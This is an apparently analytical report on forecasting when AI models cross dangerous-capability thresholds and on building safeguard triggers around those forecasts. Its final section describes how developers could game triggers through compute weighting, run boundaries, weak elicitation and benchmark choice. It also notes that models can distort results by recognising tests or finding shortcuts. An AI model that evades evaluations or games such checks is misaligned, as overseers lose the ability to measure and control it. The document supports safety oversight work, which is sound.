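Some thresholds concern how often a model does something. A model might give dangerous instructions so rarely that a test with 1,000 queries finds nothing, yet still do so every day once it answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of maximum values, to estimate from a small sample how often such behavior will occur at that larger scale.

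They first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. The highest score among n queries then grows roughly in a straight line:

ψ(n) = c + d · ln n

The constants c and d come from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks −ln p by a quarter, so the worst of 100,000 queries should work about once in 50 attempts.

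Jones and colleagues tested the method by asking Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk from any of 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tested, 72 percent were. Underestimates are usually worse than overestimates for a safeguard, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

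Most of the computation goes into estimating tiny probabilities, which can take thousands of answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then corrects for the steering. The paper also shows that a single answer per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once, but to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

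Both methods are less reliable when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries resemble the test queries, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. The forecast also covers a number of queries instead of a period of time, so converting it to a date requires an estimate of traffic. It can indicate that an existing model's safeguards will fail at scale, but not what the next model will be able to do.

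### Expert and automated forecasters

When there is no good curve to extrapolate, people can still forecast by judgement. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, gives median dates for when AI will be able to do three things: help novices acquire and use known biological weapons (late 2025), help experts develop novel ones (late 2026), and help novices develop novel ones (early 2028).

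The inputs were system cards, expert surveys, prediction platforms and trends in other fields. The author reached the late 2026 date by extrapolating METR's time horizon to estimate when an AI could reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, reasoning that such an AI could probably help expert biologists too. The author calls this a very weak proxy. Its advantage is that it gives a date, with the reasoning shown, for a threshold that most biological tests were not designed to track.

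AI models can also make forecasts, and developers could ask them for new ones every day. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested them on simulated worlds, where researchers can estimate the full range of possible outcomes. More capable models generally forecast better. But they tended to set the upper end of their ranges too low, both in a strategy game and in forecasts of past measles outbreaks. If they do the same when forecasting AI capabilities, those capabilities will exceed the top of the range more often than a developer relying on it expects.

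Models' forecasts about AI itself may also vary widely. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports several models' predictions of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the models predicted further gains, but the size of the predicted gains varied a lot, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

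Several forecasts from 2025 can now be checked against results that Anthropic and METR have published. The first three in the table come from Pimpale and colleagues (February 2025), and the last comes from Forecasting AI Futures.

| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025 | About 6 points too high |
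| Best agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026 | About a month too early |
| Best agents score 66% on Cybench in January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% in September 2025, with ten attempts per problem | Too low |
| Time horizon reaches eight hours around April 2026 | METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well above eight hours in February 2026 | About two months too late |

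These forecasts are impressive for a field that changed so much in a year. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that theirs might be too cautious because they left out models that reason at length before answering. The near-perfect date for 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was partly lucky, since its 95 percent interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

The miss on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, matters most for safeguards. The exact size of the miss is unclear because allowing ten attempts raises a score. Pimpale and colleagues pointed out at the time that developers had put far less effort into eliciting models' cyber ability than their ability to fix software, which is a likely cause of the miss. Past scores on a dangerous capability will often be low for the same reason, so forecasts based on them will predict that a threshold will be crossed later than it actually is.

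A forecast from February 2026 has proved less accurate so far. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and predicted that capabilities would soon level off. Its curve and METR's exponential one fitted the past data almost equally well and gave similar projections until about July 2026, then diverged. Other measures have shown no plateau since then. Anthropic's capabilities index was still rising in September at close to its earlier pace.

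METR's time-horizon measure can no longer clearly settle this question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the available tasks take people up to 30 hours and that longer ones would be difficult to add, so a forecaster may mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the models.

Replacing a test that is no longer useful introduces another error into forecasts. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's tasks. Progress looked about 1.2 times as fast on the new version, on a logarithmic scale. At that ratio, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would be a little under six months on the new ones, even though the models were the same. Costa concludes that a dated forecast applies to a particular version of a measurement, and a developer should state which version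 its trigger uses.

### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of scores that stayed flat and then suddenly rose comes from a reasoning benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The model earns points for each level it completes, and more for using fewer actions, with human players as the baseline.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the standard set-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6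 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in November.

A curve fitted to the spring scores would have had no upward slope and so would have given no crossing date. Adding the July result would have given a date, but a logistic curve from 0.50 percent in March to 7.8 percent in July reaches 50 percent in October or November, at least a month after GPT-6 Astra passed that level.

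Scores that low contain very little information, since unfinished levels earn nothing. No one could tell from the spring results whether a model was a few months or years away from success.

The results also depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that two settings of this kind had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with such software by December. A forecast for safeguards should use the most favourable set-up, because people trying to misuse a model will look for it.

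ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, and developers had a reason to work on it because it was famous. Scores on a weapons test that nobody trains for may rise more slowly. But a weapons score near zero is only weak evidence that it will stay low, because better general reasoning and memory could raise it too.

### Thresholds that no score measures

A trend can be extrapolated to a threshold only if the threshold is a number, and many are defined only in words, such as "significant help" to a novice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) looked for tests that could represent companies' thresholds and found a good candidate for cyberattacks, a simulated network on which success rises steadily with general capability. It found no single equivalent for biology, where the help that models give is uneven across the stages of making a weapon.

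A forecaster could extend the trend in trial scores perfectly and still not know when a threshold will be crossed, because the threshold may be higher than the maximum score. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The model multiplied their scores by 2.53, and the level of concern was a factor of five. But the group without the model had already scored 25 percent, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125 percent, as Forecasting AI Futures points out, citing Epoch AI.

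It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the prediction that AI would be able to help novices by late 2025 was right. OpenAI said at GPT-5's release that it lacked definitive evidence of such an ability, and Anthropic had said that it could not rule one out for Claude Opus 4. Prediction platforms avoid this problem by asking what companies will announce. One gave a 65 percent chance that OpenAI would report a high level of chemical, biological or nuclear capability by the end of 2025. But companies sometimes apply stronger safeguards as a precaution, so the answer to such a question depends partly on how cautious they are.

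A better approach is to estimate how much risk particular test results would imply, then forecast when models will reach those results. The Forecasting Research Institute took the first step in a survey that Forecasting AI Futures describes. Expert biologists put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3 percent. Their median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of experts on a virology test, and to 2.3 percent if it could also meet conditions such as helping 10 percent of non-experts to synthesise influenza. These estimates are only opinions, but they link a vague threshold to results that a developer can measure and extrapolate.

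### A bound instead of a date

Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter if the developer needs to know only the earliest date a model could cross the threshold. If new security takes six months to build, the developer needs to know whether a model could cross within six months, not whether it will cross in 13 months or 26. In the example with two scores, the steeper of the two alternative curves put the crossing seven months away, so the developer could wait about a month before starting work, even with almost no idea of the true date.

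This is the best argument for forecasting as a trigger, and it sets a much easier standard than most of the accuracy tests above. Forecasters still need a good model of progress, though, because a bound that comes from a fitted curve assumes that the next model will be on that curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A bound based on the spring ARC-AGI-3 scores would have failed, however wide the error bars around the slope.

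The developer could instead assume the fastest rise seen on any comparable test. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in less than six months. If a developer treated that as the worst case and needed six months to prepare its safeguards, it could never rule out a model crossing the threshold before they were ready, even if the model scored nearly zero today, so it would have to start work immediately.

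Wide bounds also cause early alarms. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A developer that acted on the early end would have had its safeguards ready 16 months before the expected date. A developer with a long record of its own forecasts could use a narrower margin, because it would know how far off they tend to be. A developer that doesn't plan to train a larger model in the next six months can also rule out a jump from a new generation of its models, and only has to allow for better post-training, tools and elicitation.

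## Acting on a forecast: buffers, lead times and decision rules

To use a forecast as a trigger, a developer has to decide how likely a model must be to cross a capability threshold, and how soon. It can work out both from how bad a false alarm or a late trigger would be and how long the safeguard takes to build. Few AI companies have published these numbers. Relief agencies that release money ahead of floods, by contrast, write their triggers down in advance.

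### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a model has a chance p of crossing a threshold, a false alarm costs F and a late trigger costs L. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of waiting is pL, so acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + L)

If a late trigger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance exceeds 5 percent. The cut-off is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 1 percent if a late trigger is 99 times as bad. Meteorologists use an equivalent rule to decide when a forecast of frost justifies gritting the roads.

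F is usually smaller than the full price of the safeguard. If this year's model stays below the threshold but next year's crosses it, the developer has bought the safeguard a year early and lost only a year's running costs and the work its staff could have done instead. Public figures for running costs are rare, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models during training and testing adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

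L is much harder to estimate, since it may include deaths. But the rule can also be used to work out what a developer's decision implies about L. A developer that waits when the chance is 10 percent is acting as if a late trigger is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and its board or a regulator can ask whether it really believes that.

The company also bears most of F, while the public bears most of L. If L is 19 times F but only a tenth of L falls on the company, a company weighing only its own costs would set the cut-off at about 34 percent instead of 5. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the cut-off, or at least approve it.

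Different actions need different cut-offs. If a late trigger causes a loss of 100 units, a precaution that would waste 1 unit if unneeded is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above about 1 percent, and one that would waste 10 units when it is above about 9 percent. If halting a training run would waste 100 units, it is worth doing only above 50 percent. These figures assume that each action would prevent the whole loss. An action that prevents only half of it needs a cut-off nearly twice as high, if it would waste little compared with the loss.

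### The period that matters

A developer that waits today can reconsider after its next test. It therefore needs to know the chance of a crossing before the safeguard could be ready if it waited for that test. If the test is d months away, takes r months to run and act on, and the safeguard takes s months to build, the period is

W = d + r + s

Suppose the next test is three months away and takes two weeks. The forecast crossing is 13 months away, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 34 months, assuming the logarithm of time follows a bell curve. The developer's cut-off is 5 percent.

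| Safeguard | Lead time | W | Chance of crossing within W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on customers' requests | 1 month | 4.5 months | 3% | Wait |
| Tighter staff access to weights | 3 months | 6.5 months | 12% | Start now |
| Security against skilled thieves | 6 months | 9.5 months | 29% | Start now |

The same forecast justifies starting the security work now, because it is slow, and leaving the filters until later. A single due date for all safeguards would hide this difference in start times.

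More frequent testing lets the developer wait longer. If the next test were one month away, W for the access controls would fall to 4.5 months and the chance to 3 percent, so the developer could wait for the result. For the six-month security work, the chance would still be 17 percent.

Even if the security work begins today, in this example there is a 9 percent chance that the model will cross the threshold during the six months the work takes. In that case, starting early would shorten the period without protection, but only slowing or stopping training could prevent it. The developer should decide in advance what would make it slow or stop training.

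### Safety buffers and Anthropic's 6x assumption

A safety buffer seems to avoid the need for a forecast, because the developer simply acts at a level well below the dangerous one. But the size of the buffer is itself a forecast of how far the model could advance before the safeguard is ready. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the buffer has to be at least

K = g^(W/12)

With ninefold yearly growth and a W of 9.5 months, K is about 5.7. If progress is twice as fast (81-fold yearly growth), K is about 32.

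Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when compute and research effort increase gradually. It doesn't assume that progress will also be gradual in calendar time, because AI may speed up research. Safeguards take calendar time to build, so a fixed compute buffer could become too small even if capabilities never jumped relative to compute and research effort.

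The developer also has to convert the buffer into a test score. In the previous section's example, a fourfold increase in compute raised a model's score from 10 to 20 percent, and the threshold was 50 percent. On that curve, a model 6x below the threshold in compute scores about 26 percent. If the true curve is twice as steep, a model with that score is only about 2.4x below the threshold.

An error of that size would have caused Anthropic's 2023 policy to fail. The policy assumed a 6x buffer and required a test after every 4x increase in effective compute. A model that barely passed one test could have grown fourfold before the next, leaving 1.5x further growth, or about ten weeks at ninefold yearly growth, to run the test and respond. With a true buffer of 2.4x, the model would have crossed the threshold before the next test was due.

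In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The policy had contained a precise number for a year without a method for checking it, though the buffer may still have been large enough.

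More recent policies tend not to give a number for the margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (not Microsoft's framework of the same name) promises "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. This is more honest than an unsupported 6x, but outsiders can't check whether the margin matches the time a safeguard takes to build. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But a margin based on ordinary growth offers little protection against a real surprise. It works best when progress is steady and the main uncertainty is measurement error.

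### Forecast clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and in the EU Code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit forecast clause. It distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing dangers, from Critical ones, which could create entirely new dangers. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a snapshot of the model to assess during development.

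These clauses cover the right period, but OpenAI doesn't specify how likely a crossing has to be, how far ahead to look or who makes the forecast. One executive could read "likely" as 20 percent and another as 60 percent, and both could claim to follow the policy.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes lead time more directly, with a buffer expressed as a capability instead of a multiple of compute. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI says that by that point it must have made significant progress on the safety, operations and security work it will need at the Critical level.

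OpenAI defines the Critical level by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm that pace, about three generations of progress would pass first, so the lagging indicator is much too slow to trigger safeguards.

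Google DeepMind's 2025 framework builds a forecast into its alert levels, which warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. This covers d in the formula above, but it covers s only if the company adds the time that safeguards take. The company plans to prepare safeguards on a timescale based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold, which would cover s if it set the alert levels to allow for that timescale.

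Google used this system for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The model passed the alert level for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google forecast that a later version might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A regulator could later compare these estimates with what happened, and so build the track record that AI forecasting lacks.

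The duty has two weaknesses. An estimate triggers no safeguard by itself, even if it puts the crossing next month. The public may also never see the estimate, because companies can publish a summary of their framework instead of the full text. OpenAI's governance framework is such a summary, and it describes the risk tiers but gives no dates for reaching them.

### Acting while a threshold cannot be ruled out

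In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. These combined stronger security for the model's weights with filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for these protections. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

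This decision dealt with uncertainty about an existing model, so it gave the company no extra time. Anthropic could act at launch because it had started preparing much earlier. It published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, about seven months before launch. The plans included a long list of security controls and four layers of protection against misuse, such as real-time filters and slower monitoring for attempts to evade them. The company could reasonably have started this work based on a forecast, long before a test result justified switching the protections on.

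Eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor. Whatever the reason for the timing, a company short of lead time can meet its deadline by changing what the safeguard has to do, so a forecast rule should fix both the standard and the date in advance.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the past few days. It introduced stricter security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

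On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. By acting before it was sure, OpenAI had gained 25 days. But eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Some of this delay followed from the separate Hugging Face security incident, so not all of it can be attributed to the Astra finding.

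The "forecasted to reach" clause should have made this less rushed. OpenAI's announcement cited recent tests, not an earlier forecast, and its 2025 framework contained no finished standard for Critical safeguards, an omission that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified such a standard. OpenAI stopped some Astra work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It is unclear from the text whether those controls count as the missing standard, and therefore whether OpenAI followed the rule.

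"Cannot rule out" works like a low, unstated probability cut-off. Its advantage is that weak tests lead to more caution instead of less, but it applies only after a model exists, when a safeguard with a six-month lead time is already late.

### Disaster relief before the disaster

Relief agencies used to raise most of their money after a flood or storm. Over the past decade, the Red Cross, the United Nations and others have set up funds that pay out on a forecast instead. They agree on the trigger, the money and the actions beforehand, so that nobody has to negotiate as the disaster unfolds.

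In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund used two triggers for floods on the Jamuna river. Agencies began to prepare when a global flood model gave a more than 50 percent chance of a one-in-five-year flood within 15 days. They acted when the national forecasting centre predicted that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level within five days. In July the forecasts met both triggers, and the fund released about $5 million. Families received around $53 each, mostly before the flood peaked. Economists later found that these families were 36 percent less likely than similar households to go a day without eating.

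The two triggers follow the logic of the cost-ratio rule. Preparing lists of recipients wastes little if no flood comes, so agencies can do it on an early and uncertain forecast. Handing out cash costs much more, so they wait for a better forecast. Lead times also determine which actions are possible. Typhoon schemes in the Philippines have about three days before landfall, which is long enough to strengthen roofs and harvest crops but not to build a sea wall.

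These agencies also decide how many false alarms they will accept. In an early project in Uganda, the Red Cross was willing to let up to half of its flood alarms be false. Forecasters could estimate that share by running their flood model on past weather and counting how often the trigger would have gone off without a flood. They also allowed for how long each action stayed useful, since water-purification tablets can still be used if the flood arrives two weeks late. Most AI safeguards stay useful for much longer, which is another reason to count an early alarm as only partly false.

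AI developers can copy this set-up, with written triggers, money set aside in advance, a cheap first stage and a forecaster who does not also decide whether to pay. They can't copy the false-alarm estimate, because rivers flood repeatedly but a company crosses a particular capability threshold only once, and changes in training make old cases a poor guide to new ones. Pooling forecasts across companies and thresholds would help, but would still produce dozens of cases at best.

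### Whether a forecast can bind a company

One objection to acting on a forecast is that it is too easy to dispute. In the previous section's example, halving the slope of a curve moved the predicted crossing from 11x to 115x the current compute. A company that wants to keep training can nearly always find a reasonable curve to justify it, but a regulator can find another that justifies stopping, and no test can show which is right before the model exists.

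Amodei's legislative proposal faces a similar difficulty. He wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but thinks the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. If experts can't agree on the risk from a model they can test, they are unlikely to agree on the risk from one that hasn't been built.

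If the company agrees on a rule in advance, the argument happens before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. The company can name the forecasters, the data, the period and the cut-off before it has a product waiting for release. For example, three outside forecasters could estimate every quarter the chance that any of the company's models will cross a threshold within W months. If their median exceeded 5 percent, the security work would start automatically. Only the board could stop it, and it would have to publish its reasons. People could still dispute the forecast, but only by persuading the named forecasters.

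A low cut-off also means that many disagreements between forecasters don't affect the decision. If the three forecasters say 8, 15 and 40 percent, all of them are above a cut-off of 5 percent. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the decision would depend on which forecaster was followed. Forecasts are therefore much better suited to triggering precautions with a low F than to triggering a halt.

Most current policies are worded too loosely to include even this modest kind of rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Under California's SB-53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A clause about models "forecasted to reach" a threshold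 would be hard to enforce if the company never has to produce a forecast, but adding a number and a date would make it much easier.

Some companies will respond to a rigid rule by promising less, and the rule can also turn out to be wrong. After a year with its first policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility. These problems are serious if a rule forces a company to stop training, but much less so if it makes the company begin security work six months early, because a mistake then does less harm and the company has less reason to rewrite the rule.

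A company can also replace the disputed judgement with a trigger that is easier to observe. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It no longer had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold before writing a report. "Clearly" leaves some room for argument, but far less than a forecast of when AI could replace the company's researchers.

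### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a speed limit that works on the same principle. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could substantially extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human understanding or involvement.

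The wait starts whenever a model is much stronger than the last one, whether or not anyone has forecast that it is dangerous. The company then has time to test the model before using it to speed up development of the next one. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a close look at a model takes up to about two weeks. That would leave roughly six to eleven weeks to respond, which may be enough to improve monitoring but not to complete six months of security work. The wait also doesn't protect the model's weights from theft.

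Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The delay applies to each model that advances the frontier and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Two weeks could be just enough for the tests but would leave almost no time to act on a bad result. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude, in which case the delays would total only 84 days.

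Computer models of AI progress also suggest modest delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

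Besides causing delay, a waiting period guarantees a minimum time for testing and repair, which a company lacks when a forecast fails. By that standard, 60 days is useful, while 14 days would serve only as a trial run. The agency in Amodei's proposal would still need a basis for choosing the length, and the most defensible is the lead time of the slowest safeguard that the new model might require.

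## How developers and models can game each trigger

Stronger safeguards take money and time, so a company that has tied them to a trigger has a reason to hope the trigger doesn't go off. The company rarely has to falsify anything to prevent that, because every trigger depends on choices that reasonable engineers could make differently. A team that wants a particular result can keep choosing the options that lead to it, perhaps without noticing. Models can also distort the results by recognising tests or finding shortcuts through them.

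### Effective compute and the boundaries of a run

A developer that measures effective compute has to choose the data on which it compares models. Suppose a new model's gain is worth 6x its predecessor's compute on code but only 2.5x on general text, and a rule requires testing at 4x. If the developer weights the two equally and takes a geometric average, the gain is 3.9x and no test is required. If code counts for 60 percent, the gain is 4.2x and a test is due. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the developer chose the weighting before or after seeing the result.

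The choice of baseline can matter even more. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, three consecutive 3x gains never trigger a 4x rule, even though they compound to 27x. Anthropic's former rule avoided this by comparing each model with the last fully assessed model.

Developers also decide where one training run ends and another begins. Microsoft screens a model again if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute, so two rounds of 30 percent each would not trigger a new screening unless the company added them together. A developer that must have safeguards in place before a run starts could call the first two months of training an experiment. Under a waiting period like Amodei's, it could declare an early snapshot finished so that the wait begins, then keep training. Logs of hardware use would reveal all of this, but outsiders don't normally see those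 logs.

### Weak elicitation and launch pressure

A developer can keep a snapshot below a threshold by not trying very hard to draw out its ability. In one test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, so the scaffold determined whether the model fell short of the 8-hour level or passed the 40-hour level.

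Anthropic published both results. It also disclosed that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, and it re-ran Opus 4.6's tests after finding the bug. If Anthropic had published only the lower scores, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt them. Low scores from a mid-training snapshot are even easier to accept, because people expect an unfinished model to do badly.

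Pre-release tests have the same weakness, and launch deadlines make it worse. A team with two weeks left can elicit weakly without intending to, because it runs out of time and reports what it has. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task under severe time limits, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It missed the fifth partly because time ran out. Anthropic rightly presented the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the upper limit.

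Testing during training reduces this pressure because no launch depends on a given week's result. But a high score may halt an expensive run, so the team still has a reason to want a low one.

### Which benchmarks count, and for how long

Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in its capabilities index. It uses the benchmarks its staff regularly track and admits that this creates a selection effect. If a company stopped tracking the tests on which its models improved fastest, its index would rise more slowly, even though every score in it would be correct.

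Dropping saturated benchmarks has a similar effect. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not yet speed up AI research much, because a model that failed them probably lacked the necessary skills. Recent models passed the top human level on all of them. Anthropic then stopped using the tasks in its decision and stopped publishing those with a maximum score. This was consistent, because the company had never treated a pass as proof of danger. But the models' success left less evidence, and the decision on Mythos Preview rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

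Microsoft's 70 percent rule could cause the same problem if the score that disqualifies a benchmark should also have triggered deeper tests. A developer should be allowed to retire a saturated benchmark only after acting on the score that showed it was saturated.

### Where the old trend ends

Anyone who measures acceleration has to decide when the old pace ended. In the earlier example with four invented models, moving the breakpoint back by one model cut the slope ratio from 2 to 1.29.

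METR ran into this problem when it assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It placed the break in the trend at October 2025 and estimated that Anthropic's index had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers gave 1.4, and that other reasonable analysis choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could defend almost any estimate in that range.

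Anthropic's baseline ran through Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it included some of the months that METR counts as fast. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the baseline for that reason. But METR's estimate makes it less certain that the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-time event rather than part of a lasting acceleration.

### The doubling threshold in practice

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

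METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment.

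All of these statements could be sincere. When the estimate is that close to two, the conclusion depends on whether the company has to show that it is below the threshold or someone else has to show that it is above. Under its policy, Anthropic decides whether progress has doubled, and people who read only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### Choosing a forecast

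Forecasts leave developers the same kind of freedom, because they can choose which trend to extrapolate. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. A threshold three doublings away would be crossed in 21 months on the slower trend and in about ten and a half on the faster one. A developer that had promised to start security work once a crossing was less than a year away could use the slower trend to justify waiting, even though the faster one would require it to start now.

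Outsiders are more likely to notice this than to notice weak elicitation, because METR's data are public and anyone can fit the other curve. They can't check a forecast this way if it relies on internal scores.

### Models that recognise a test

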